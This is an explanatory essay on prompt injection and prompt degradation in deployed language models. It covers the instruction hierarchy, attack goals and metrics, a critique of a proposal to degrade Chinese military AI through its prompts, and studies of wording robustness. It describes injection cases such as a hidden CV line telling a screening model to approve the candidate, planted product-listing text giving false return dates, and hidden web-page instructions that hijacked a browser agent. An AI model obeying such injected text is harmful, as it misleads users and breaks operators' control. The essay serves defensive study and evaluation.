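# Attacking the prompts of generative AI systems: what it can and cannot do to a deployed model

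## How text steers a deployed model, and how control differs from degradation

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build these models into chatbots, search assistants and coding tools, and also into agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A model in real use inside a product is called a deployed model. The firm that runs the product seldom retrains the model for the job and instead writes instructions in ordinary language. Writing and arranging these instructions is called prompt engineering. Instructions are cheap and quick to change, but they sit in the same text as everything else the model reads, so an outsider who can add to or alter that text may be able to take control of the model or make it work worse. One large family of these attacks is usually called prompt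 injection, a name that dates from 2022. A later proposal applies the idea to military AI, treating prompts as a weak point.

### One stream of text

A model works on tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ),

and the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the longer text. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe a chatbot as this step repeated until it yields whole sentences, and an agent as the same process with an output that a computer then executes. An agent that looks up an order has produced tokens, like any chatbot, and another program has run them.

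Once training has fixed a model's parameters, only the tokens x₁ to xₜ, which make up the context, affect the next token. The product's software assembles the context for every answer. It usually puts the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions for every conversation) first, followed by the conversation so far, any documents it has fetched for the model to answer from, and the results of any tools. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the context as a single continuous stream, which modern models divide with role tags, short markers that show whether text comes from the system, the user or a tool. The tags are tokens too, so an operator's rule and a sentence from a stranger's web page reach the model in the same form and go through the same computation, and the only formal difference between them is their label.

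Engineers have solved this problem in other systems. Telephone switches once took their commands over the same line that carried the caller's voice, so a caller could operate them by whistling. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, recounts how Signaling System 7 moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s, after which whistling no longer worked. Databases were open to a similar attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the typed text separately from the command so that the database never treats it as one.

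No such repair is available for language models, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A parameterised query works because the database engine already distinguishes instructions from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token and makes no such distinction. The standard American taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), likewise traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. (The National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, published it as NIST AI 100-2 E2025.) David C concludes that prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way SQL injection can be. This argument rests on how the models are built and seems right about guarantees,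 but only testing can show how often attacks work on a given product.

Removing every command from incoming documents would not help much either, because whether a sentence is a command depends on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives an example of an email that is plain information in one setting and carries a directive in another, with the same wording. People also want models to follow instructions in documents, such as when they ask an assistant to work through a to-do list.

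### Where text enters: an invented shop

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances runs a customer-service assistant. It uses the shop's help pages and product listings to answer questions, looks up orders, and can issue small refunds. Text enters its context in at least five places.

| Text in the context | Who can write there | Whose requests it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop's own staff, or an insider or intruder with their access | Every customer's |
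| User message | The customer, including anything the customer pastes in | That customer's own, unless the assistant can change shared records |
| Retrieved document (help page, product listing, review) | Staff and suppliers; for reviews, any member of the public | Those of every customer whose question brings the document up |
| Tool description (a note on what a tool does and how to call it) | Whoever supplies the tool, often an outside firm | Those of every customer for whom the tool is on offer, even if the model never calls it |
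| Tool result (order status, courier's note, email) | Whoever fills in the data: couriers, other buyers, senders of email | Those of the customers whose requests trigger the lookup |

The more conversations a piece of text reaches, the fewer people can usually write or edit it. The system prompt is part of every conversation, but few people can edit it. Anyone can write a review of a toaster, but it will reach only people who ask about that toaster. Tool descriptions are perhaps an exception, since an outside firm writes them and they load into every conversation.

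*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers along much the same lines. Some can only send messages and read the replies. Others control outside content that the application will later fetch, tamper with plug-ins and tools before the operator installs them, or have an insider's access to prompts and settings. One person may use several of these kinds of access in turn, for instance by probing the assistant as an ordinary customer before planting text on a page that it retrieves.

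Prompt injection is text written to make a model take it as an instruction when the model should treat it as data or give it less authority. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect injection, the text arrives in outside content, and the attacker may never use the product. In David C's example, a recruiter's software scores CVs with a language model, and a candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. Vassilev and colleagues tie direct injection to *query access* (the attacker can send the model messages) and indirect injection to *resource control* (the attacker can change something the model will read). They point out that the victim of indirect injection is often the user. In the shop, a customer who tries to talk the assistant into a refund is attacking the shop, while a supplier who plants a line in a product listing may be attacking the shop's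 customers.

Altering the system prompt differs from injection. If a disgruntled employee rewrites the shop's system prompt, the assistant follows the new instructions because it is supposed to follow the system prompt, not because it has mistaken other text for instructions.

### The instruction hierarchy

Since the context has no built-in ranks, AI companies train models to behave as though it did. The instruction hierarchy is a rule for which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues proposed it in 2024 with three levels, and OpenAI has since added a fourth. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the current order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI keeps the system level for itself and leaves the developer level to the business that builds the product, so the shop's standing instructions would go in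 at the developer level. Retrieved pages normally come in as tool results and rank last, though carelessly written software may paste them into a higher-ranking message, which gives them authority they should not have.

Guo and colleagues define the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the i-th role's instructions would accept, counting down from the top. Then

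Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply lies in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Say the shop forbids its assistant to promise refunds above £50. A customer who asks for an answer in French gets one, because the assistant can reply in French without breaking that rule. If the customer demands a promise of £200, no reply can satisfy both the customer and the shop, so the assistant follows the shop's rule. It also ignores a courier's note that asks for the same promise, because the note ranks even lower than the customer's request. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor told not to give answers away. When a student asks for just the answer, a model that follows the hierarchy offers a first step in the factoring instead.

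Other documents put the idea in terms of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives every instruction an authority level. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for the parties whose instructions carry weight, namely Anthropic, operators and users. Someone whose toaster review the model reads is not a principal. They also acknowledge that the model's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

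The reason for that concession is how a model learns the hierarchy. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each exercise paired a simple high-ranking rule with a low-ranking message meant to break it. A second model wrote that message, tried it on the model in training, and revised it over a fixed number of attempts. A short Python program then checked whether the reply had kept the rule. After this training, GPT-5-Mini kept to the hierarchy in 94.1% of cases on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. General quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate in chat comparisons against an older OpenAI model dropping from 0.71 to 0.66. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) observes that ordinary training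 data also push models toward this hierarchy, though nobody intends it, because in most recorded conversations the assistant obeys the system and the user, and seldom a tool.

This kind of training changes the probabilities of a model's outputs, but it doesn't add a mechanism that checks a sentence's rank before the sentence can affect them. Ye and colleagues found that how a text sounds largely determines which source a model attributes it to, regardless of the text's tag.

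Models vary widely in how often they follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, some between the system prompt and the user, others between the user and text inside a tool result. Overall compliance with the higher-ranking side ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. It averaged 84.6% when the user conflicted with the system prompt and 69.6% when a tool result conflicted with the user. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 55.5% on the tool conflicts, compared with 79.3% for closed models.

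Compliance also depended on the wording of the system prompt, which would not be true of a real barrier. When the researchers added a detailed warning about injected text to the system prompt, average compliance on the tool conflicts rose from 63.4% to 76.2%. It rose from 31.0% to 88.9% for Grok 4.20 but stayed near 5% for Qwen 3 235B.

One model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted every tool conflict in the set. This shows how far training can go, but the set consists of fixed templates, and a model may resist less when an attacker can keep rewriting the attack. Before its extra training, GPT-5-Mini held out in 99% of cases on one standard password-guarding test, but in 63.8% against the adaptive human testers.

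Hard barriers exist outside the model. If the shop's payment software rejects any refund above £50, no wording in the context will produce a £200 refund. David C recommends that designers rely mainly on such limits.

### Two goals, four kinds of damage

An attacker who can get text into a model's context may want to control the model or degrade it. *Control* means making the model do a particular thing the attacker chose. *Degradation* means making the model less accurate, more likely to refuse, slower or more expensive to run, regardless of what it outputs.

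Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks differently, by which property of the system suffers. For generative AI they list four goals, and the shop can supply an example of each:

- Availability breakdown: other people lose timely and consistent access to the system's outputs or functions. The assistant stops answering questions about returns.
- Integrity violation: the system fails at its intended purpose and produces output that suits the attacker. The assistant quotes a false return period.
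- Privacy compromise: restricted information gets out. The assistant reveals another customer's address.
- Misuse enablement: someone gets round the limits that the system's owner has placed on its use. The assistant writes something that the shop and the model's developer both forbid.

Control can do damage under any of these headings, though most of the cases that worry operators concern integrity and privacy. Degradation falls under availability and part of integrity. Wrong answers are failures of integrity. An assistant that misstates the return period still replies at once, so customers have the service but have lost its correctness. Vassilev and colleagues put "arbitrarily incorrect summaries" in this class, which fits their definition because an attacker who wants only errors gets output that suits that purpose. Refusals and delays are failures of availability, because a customer who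 is refused an answer loses the service and one who waits ten minutes for a reply loses some of it. The taxonomy's examples include injected text that sets the model a long task before it may answer, and text that tells it that some tool is off limits.

The same injected sentence can serve either goal. For example, a toaster's listing might contain a line directing the assistant to tell customers that the return period has ended. If the supplier planted it to avoid paying for returns, this is control, because the supplier needs that exact message. It is degradation if the line came from somebody with a grudge against the shop, who could have used any other false statement just as well. The text, the reply and the NIST category are identical in both cases. If the line instead directed the assistant to decline all questions about returns, the failure would be one of availability, but the goal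 could still be either, because a supplier gains when customers give up.

An attacker needs more to go right to control a model than to degrade it. The supplier fails if the assistant gets muddled and quotes some other wrong date, but any muddle is enough for the person with the grudge. Degradation does not even need an instruction, since irrelevant or badly typed text may lower a model's accuracy.

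Some evidence suggests that spoiling an answer is easier than causing a forbidden act. In the tool conflicts that McCauley and colleagues ran, models on average kept to the user's task in 80.3% of cases when injected text was meant to disclose information, and in 77.7% when it was meant to cause an unauthorised action. The figure fell to 66.7% when the text targeted the answer's accuracy or completeness, and to 49.8% when it targeted the answer's language or form. Injected requests to close other people's support tickets failed 94.0% of the time, while requests to misreport what a tool had returned failed only 45.4%. Because somebody chose the content of every injection, these results do not isolate degradation in the strict sense. Still, they suggest that training has concentrated on the dramatic failures. Limits in outside software have the same bias, since the shop can cap refunds in code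 but has no comparable way to limit false statements about its toasters.

Control and degradation both differ from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to break its own rules, for example by writing material that its developer forbids. An assistant that quotes a wrong return date has not broken a safety policy. Natanzi and Tang distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection, which can also be used to steal data or misuse tools.

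### How to measure each

For degradation the natural measure is the change in utility. Utility is how well the model does its legitimate work, usually its score on a benchmark, and the change is

ΔU = U(under attack) − U(clean),

with both scores taken on the same items. Suppose the shop has 200 test questions. The assistant gets 184 right on clean text (92%) and 158 right when an attacker has tampered with the context (79%), so ΔU is −13 percentage points. Using the same items matters because a harder set of questions would lower the score with no attacker present. It also lets the tester see what lies beneath the net figure, where perhaps 30 answers went wrong and 4 that had been wrong came right. Small changes deserve suspicion. Model output varies from run to run, and even in the large test by McCauley and colleagues the overall score of one model had a standard deviation of 2.5 points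 over five runs.

A refusal normally scores as a wrong answer, so ΔU does not distinguish refusals from errors. A tester who wants to tell integrity failures from availability failures has to count refusals separately. ΔU can also miss delay, because a correct reply that takes ten minutes still counts as correct unless the test sets a time limit. Studies of slow or costly answers therefore report seconds, tokens or money.

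The usual measure of control is the attack success rate after k attempts, the share of test scenarios in which at least one of k tries reaches the attacker's goal. If every try had the same independent chance p of working, the rate would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and an attack that works 2% of the time would succeed in 18% of scenarios after ten tries and 87% after a hundred. Real rates can be lower than this formula predicts because some scenarios resist every try, or higher because attackers learn from their failures. The chance to try again also depends on the attacker's position. A customer can keep rephrasing a request. A supplier who plants one line learns little about what it did, but the line gets another try each time a customer asks about the toaster.

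A model can have a low attack success rate and still be a bad assistant, because a model that refuses everything performs no forbidden act. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests made to look forbidden and counted a refusal of these as a failure. McCauley and colleagues accept a refusal as a pass in tests of a simple prohibition, so they separately scored 365 scenarios without any conflict and checked a sample of the passes under attack to see whether the model had also finished the user's task. In the scenarios without conflict, models averaged 96.6% in the system-prompt track and 98.3% in the tool track.

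## The proposal to weaken military AI by attacking its prompts

Chuck de Caro, who spent 24 years as a consultant to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argues that the United States needs a doctrine for weakening Chinese military AI. He has published the argument at least three times, in Blaze Media in August 2024 (*US must develop countermeasures against Chinese AI*) and early 2025 (*Memo to Hegseth*), and on the defence-technology site C4ISRNET in March 2025. In each, he argues that a language model can be degraded by polluting its data or by attacking its "prompt engineering".

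De Caro says very little about prompts. He defines prompt engineering, adds that a programming error will make the model "hallucinate", and moves on to data. In the memo the error became "deliberate", which makes it sabotage, but the word is missing again from the C4ISRNET version. He never explains who would introduce the error or how they would reach the instructions.

### The comparison with chaff

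German radar in the Second World War located aircraft from the echoes of radio pulses. The British physicist Joan Curran worked out the best size and shape for strips of aluminium foil, which the Americans called chaff, to defeat it. The echoes from thousands of strips in the air overloaded the radar. De Caro wants "AI chaff" that would hide information about American weapons from Chinese models in the same way.

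The comparison holds in one important respect, since neither chaff nor polluted data requires access to the enemy's equipment. A radar set has to receive whatever comes back, and a model that reads the open web is similarly exposed. De Caro also recognises that the effect wears off. Chaff falls to the ground, and he writes that data would have to be polluted continuously.

But a radar set picks up every echo in its beam, whereas a model receives only the text that its training or its search software brings in. A planted page that no search returns has no effect on the answer. Radar operators who see a screen full of echoes know that somebody is jamming them, but chaff still works because they have few other ways to find a bomber at night. An analyst whose assistant produces nonsense can read the documents instead.

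### Ambiguous weapon names

De Caro's main example is giving weapons confusing names. He notes that searching for "Flying Prostitute" leads to the B-26 bomber, "Gilda" with "Atoll" leads to an atomic bomb that carried a photo of Rita Hayworth, and "Tonopah" with "Goatsucker" leads to the F-117 stealth fighter. He concludes that search is easily fooled, and suggests naming the next American fighter after the adult-film actress Stormy Daniels so that Chinese soldiers waste time on irrelevant pictures.

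His three searches suggest the opposite, since each strange nickname leads the searcher to the right weapon. In two of them, a second word clarifies the first, and an analyst could do the same by adding "fighter" to the query. The Stormy Daniels suggestion is different because it would give the weapon a name that already appears on a vast number of unrelated pages. These might bury the few relevant ones if someone searched for the name alone.

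This trick affects search results and, over time, training data, but not the model's instructions. It could still degrade an answer if the software retrieves irrelevant documents into the context, but probably not by much, because language models are good at using the rest of a question to work out what a name refers to. De Caro's "more sophisticated" version, which combines retailers' names with common words such as "bicycle" and pays a media agency to promote the result, is also data pollution.

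### Who could write into a military model's context

Such attacks would have targets. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024 for command, intelligence and targeting technology. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents for tools built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

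Armies seldom publish how such tools assemble their prompts. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) describes one design from a patent by a research institute of the state-owned arms maker NORINCO. It pairs a language model for intelligence work with prompt templates in five parts: role, instruction, context, input data and output indicator. The developers write the role and the instruction, while news reports and social media content come in as input data. The patent doesn't prove that the system is in service. But if the PLA uses templates like these, an outsider can reach the input data far more easily than the instruction. Rewriting the template would take an insider or a break-in. Insiders or intruders have changed the standing instructions of commercial products, including the chatbot Grok and Amazon's coding assistant Q.

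Typing into the system as a user is hard too, at least on the American side. According to Joint Base San Antonio, the US military's assistant platform, GenAI.mil, is open only to people who have a military access card and are on the department's unclassified network. The specialists quoted in TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* so tied their warning of espionage by prompt injection to compromised accounts or workstations. There are many accounts to compromise, however, as Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing.

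Attackers can reach a military model through the outside content it reads. Haver also reports that in December 2024 a centre of China's Academy of Military Sciences applied for a patent on a model that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. Whoever runs one of those websites can put text into that model's context without access to a PLA network. The American platform is similarly exposed because its first model, Google's Gemini for Government, retrieves documents and is "web-grounded against Google Search", in the words of the War Department (2025). De Caro remarks that even air-gapped systems, which have no connection to the internet, can be affected when they take in updates from online sources. This is probably the soundest step in his argument, and it means the realistic way to attack prompts is through indirect prompt injection or simply misleading text.

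An attack could also use text that insiders share. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists "persistent projects and reusable playbooks" among the features of the military version of Grok. A bad line in a popular playbook could affect many people's work and would outlast any single conversation.

### Whether "hallucination" is the right word

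A hallucination is usually a false statement that a model makes up without support from its sources, and it can occur without an attacker or a programming error. A model that faithfully summarises a forged report is repeating the forger's falsehood, and one that obeys an order hidden in a web page has followed the wrong party. De Caro's term "hallucination" would fit only if tampering made the model invent more than it otherwise does, and he offers no measurement of that.

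The difference matters for defence. The War Department presents web search as a way to reduce hallucinations, and it may well do so, but it also brings strangers' text into the model's context.

De Caro's one example of prompt engineering gone wrong is Google's Gemini, whose image generator produced black Nazi soldiers and female popes in February 2024. He calls this hallucination, yet in the two Blaze Media versions he also complains that Google never said who had selected the people in charge of the prompt engineering. If their instructions caused the images, the model was roughly following them. The case partly supports him, because it suggests that a few ill-judged instructions can spoil a product for every user. But no enemy wrote those instructions, and the results were so conspicuous that they made Google, in his words, a "laughingstock".

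### Warnings from officers and security specialists

Those who warn of prompt injection against military assistants mostly worry that an attacker could take control of them. Liav Caspi, a former member of Israel's military cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News in November 2025 that an injected assistant is "like having a spy in your ranks" and might delete records or bias decisions. The evidence comes from civilian products whose makers also supply armed forces. One researcher hid instructions in a document about horses and got OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, to reply with a slogan instead of an analysis. Another found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that may have let attackers steal emails. OpenAI's chief information security officer called prompt injection "unsolved". The AI Now Institute adds that agents used to check untrusted software for weaknesses must read material that an attacker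 controls.

None of these is a successful attack on a military system. Caspi co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest, but his argument doesn't depend on that. If military customers use the same kinds of model to read the same kinds of outside text, it is hard to see why they would be immune.

Caspi proposes limiting what the assistant can reach. The US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that restricts which Army data a model can use and isolates those data from prompts and outside sources. Caspi compares an assistant compromised by prompt injection in such a system to an insider locked in one room. These restrictions work well against theft but less well against degradation, because the assistant can still write a bad summary of the data it is allowed to use.

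### Chinese work on countering AI

Chinese planners have a broader version of de Caro's idea. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a PLA doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" that simultaneously targets an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power. In one exercise, the Red side set out decoy guns and fake unit signatures. The Blue side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at them, gave away its own positions and lost more than half its fire units. These decoys are much closer to chaff than renaming a fighter is, but they targeted sensors and the software that interprets sensor data rather than prompts.

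Prompts are a small part of that account. The doctrine includes crafted inputs that send enemy algorithms on fruitless searches, and Chinese firms such as Tencent Cloud sell tools to block prompt injection. Defense One suggests that these tools also give their makers practice at attack. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence of a plan. A 2026 study from the Academy of Military Sciences, on short added phrases that lower a model's accuracy, is more direct evidence of interest.

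PLA researchers also worry about risks to their own side. According to Haver, some warned in 2023 that rivals could use generative AI to forge technical documents, and others wrote in 2024 that current models hallucinate too badly to be used directly in open-source intelligence. Cheung and Lau cite Chinese evaluations in which one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Such flaws could help an attacker, because extra errors are hard to spot in a model that already makes many, but officers who distrust a model are also more likely to check it.

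### RAND's feasibility study

The most careful case for scepticism predates military chatbots. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on systems that recognise vehicles and voices. They concluded that such attacks posed less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implied. However, they looked only at attempts to hide things and left decoys, which are more like chaff, for future work.

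Zhang and colleagues cut an image model's detection rate to nearly zero by digitally adding coloured patches designed to confuse it. On a real Jeep filmed from a drone, the patches stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They also calculated that a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would still let the system identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second and independent errors.

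They then simulated small radar reflectors on top of vehicles. These lowered the recognition score from 57 to 32 out of 100, and retraining the model on such images brought it back to 56. With recorded voices, crude methods did better than clever ones. A system that identified speakers with 82% accuracy fell to 70% under a sophisticated computed attack, to 56% with added static and to 32% with a lower sampling rate. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the inventors of the sophisticated attack had aimed it at transcription.)

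These physical obstacles mostly don't apply to language models. A sentence on a web page has no viewing angle, and it can reach the model exactly as the attacker typed it. Language models are also harder to repair. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the US Army War College, points out that staff can in principle check whether a classifier has identified a vehicle correctly and retrain it if not, while models that help with intelligence analysis and planning pose a different challenge. RAND's later work on generative AI is less reassuring than the 2022 study. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identify 31 classes of weakness, many of them only partly patchable, and count the context window and retrieval among the major points of exposure. However, they rate training data as the greatest risk overall, which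 favours the first half of de Caro's proposal over the second.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues set aside attacks from inside the network partly because an intruder there could do more destructive things, and that objection still applies. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise concludes that, given access, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. Somebody who can edit a PLA model's system prompt may well be able to copy the files the model reads. The best reply is that damage that goes unnoticed can be worth more than theft or destruction, and Zhang and colleagues accept that an intruder could alter data subtly while keeping access.

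### What would have to be true

Whether the proposal would work against a particular system depends on facts that are mostly secret, starting with what the attacker can access. The system may or may not fetch text that the attacker can write, and that text would also have to get through filtering and ranking into the context for questions that matter. If the attack would work only through the operator's own instructions, it matters whether the attacker can reach them and whether the same access would allow a more useful attack.

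The proposal also depends on how long the text stays in place, who reviews the templates, playbooks and sources, and whether the text still works after the operator changes the model. Zhang and colleagues drew a relevant lesson from the radar war, where the advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice a defeated device, withdraw it and field a replacement. They estimated that software updates take hours, but called the time needed to detect an attack "highly variable", since it depends on luck and on how often someone checks.

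The last question is whether accuracy falls far enough to affect decisions without anyone noticing. Suppose an assistant is normally right 90% of the time and an attack lowers this to 80%. An officer who checks 20 answers a week should expect two errors in a normal week and four under attack. But four or more errors also occur in about 13% of normal weeks, so one such week is weak evidence of an attack. If the officer checks 200 answers a week, the expected number of errors rises from 20 to 40, and 40 errors would almost never occur in a normal week.

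## Rewording, formatting and typing errors

The mildest way to tamper with a model's context is to change a request's wording, spelling, punctuation or layout without changing its meaning, so that a person would still give the same answer. A filter that looks for planted commands won't catch these changes because the altered text contains none. Users often make such changes by accident, so most of the research is about reliability, and its numbers need some interpretation before they can be applied to deliberate attacks.

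### PromptRobust

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark also known as PromptBench, is the best-known early test. It divides each input into an instruction and a sample (the text to work on) and alters only the instruction, because one bad instruction can spoil the answers to every sample. It makes changes at four levels, using two methods for each of the first three.

| Level | Change to the instruction | Average relative loss |
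|---|---|---|
| Characters | Letters added, dropped, repeated or swapped | 17% and 21% |
| Words | Synonyms, or other words that fit the context | 31% and 33% |
| Sentences | Irrelevant text added at the end | 11% and 12% |
| Meaning | The instruction written in one of six other languages, then translated into English | 22% |

These losses are relative to the clean score, so a fall from 90% to 60% counts as a 33% loss. They are averages over 13 datasets, which cover eight tasks including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics. Zhu, Wang and colleagues started with nine models and dropped three that did badly even on clean prompts. Among the rest, the average loss was 69% for Vicuna-13B, 51% for Llama 2 13B, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4.

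Most of these figures overstate how much ordinary mistakes lower a model's score, because for most of the changes, software had searched for versions that lowered it. The search took about 100 passes through a dataset on average. The figure for GPT-4, however, may be too low. Searching on GPT-4 itself would have cost too much, so it was tested only on wordings that had lowered ChatGPT's score, and such wordings transferred poorly between models. Some of the changes also altered the meaning, although at least 85% of the people asked found the altered prompts acceptable.

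Instructions with three worked examples lost about 21%, compared with 33% or 34% for instructions without examples, which is useful to know when writing prompts.

### Changes of layout

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work on prompt formatting, including FormatSpread, a method by Sclar and colleagues that varies only features such as separators, capitals and spacing. It also covers a study in which Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions, over 6.5 million instances in all, and found that the wording could change which model performed best.

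In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) built on FormatSpread. Their formats differed in six ways, such as whether the word "question" appeared in capitals and whether the answer options were labelled with letters or numbers. They tested eight open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, then two much larger models on 10 of those tasks. Their main measure was the spread, the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

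On those 10 tasks, the average spread was 16.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. On individual tasks, the spread for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points. Asking the same question in several formats and taking the majority answer cut the average spread to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1, but the operator pays for every extra run.

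### Correct answers marked as wrong

Some of this apparent damage may come from the scoring. Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to a shop's assistant and scores the replies with a simple program that compares them with an answer key. The assistant answers 90 correctly, and the program gives it a score of 90. The tester then rewords the questions. The assistant again answers 90 correctly but phrases some replies differently, for instance "thirty days" where the key has "30 days". The program marks 15 of the correct answers as wrong and gives a score of 75. The measured change in utility is −15 points, even though the assistant answered just as many questions correctly as before.

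Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that errors of this kind account for much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method either extracted an answer using fixed rules or compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. In the alternative method, a second language model received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer in meaning.

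On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. On the MATH benchmark, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent formulas, both methods gave similarly stable results. This supports the argument because it suggests that the problem is crude scoring rules, not automatic scoring as such.

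Which scoring rules are crude depends on the prompt. Seleznyov and colleagues tested the same Gemma model and got the opposite pattern. The standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, and about 16 when the model wrote out an answer that had to match the key exactly. Their prompts included two worked examples in the format under test, which perhaps showed the model what kind of answer to give. They concluded that generating answers makes models more sensitive to format, but some of those 16 points may come from correct answers that failed the match.

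A model used as a judge can be unreliable too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models compared pairs of answers under two equivalent wordings of the judging prompt. One kept its majority verdict on 8 of 10 questions and the other on 7. But choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking a reply against a key, and when Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of the replies, their marks agreed closely with the judge's.

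For each benchmark, people marked the replies to 50 questions under all 12 prompts. Across the six benchmarks, the 12 replies were all right or all wrong for only 73% of questions, and for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that wording has minimal impact, which seems too strong. The average score barely changes because rewording makes some answers wrong and others right, and a stable average doesn't help a user who asks only one question.

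The objection also matters less when another program reads the model's output. If the shop's refund software accepts only "30 days", a reply of "thirty days" breaks the service even though a customer would understand it.

### Tests on newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several open-weight models on existing benchmarks, after changing the questions in ways that should not change the answers. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the model had to answer with an option's letter. Reviewers and a judge model checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

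The table shows the loss in percentage points under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over those six benchmarks. "Spelling and spacing" covers typing errors, extra spaces, split or merged words and missing small words. "Padding" means characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. "Added context" means additions such as a persona or an emotional phrase.

| Model | Spelling and spacing | Padding | Added context | Rewording |
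|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding hardly affects the two commercial models but lowers the small Llama model's score by more than 20 points. Spelling and spacing errors lower all the models' scores by similar amounts. Rewording has very little effect except on GPT-5, but GPT-4o wrote the new versions and may have cleaned up the questions while rewording them. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning.

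Every figure in the table is the worst of several results, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once. Picking the lowest of several noisy scores exaggerates the loss. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, shows how to check for this. Its pipelines extract the small flaws that reviewers find in a paper. The flaws extracted with reworded prompts overlapped with the original set by 0.75, while two runs of the original prompt overlapped by only 0.68, so in that case rewording made no more difference than running the same prompt again.

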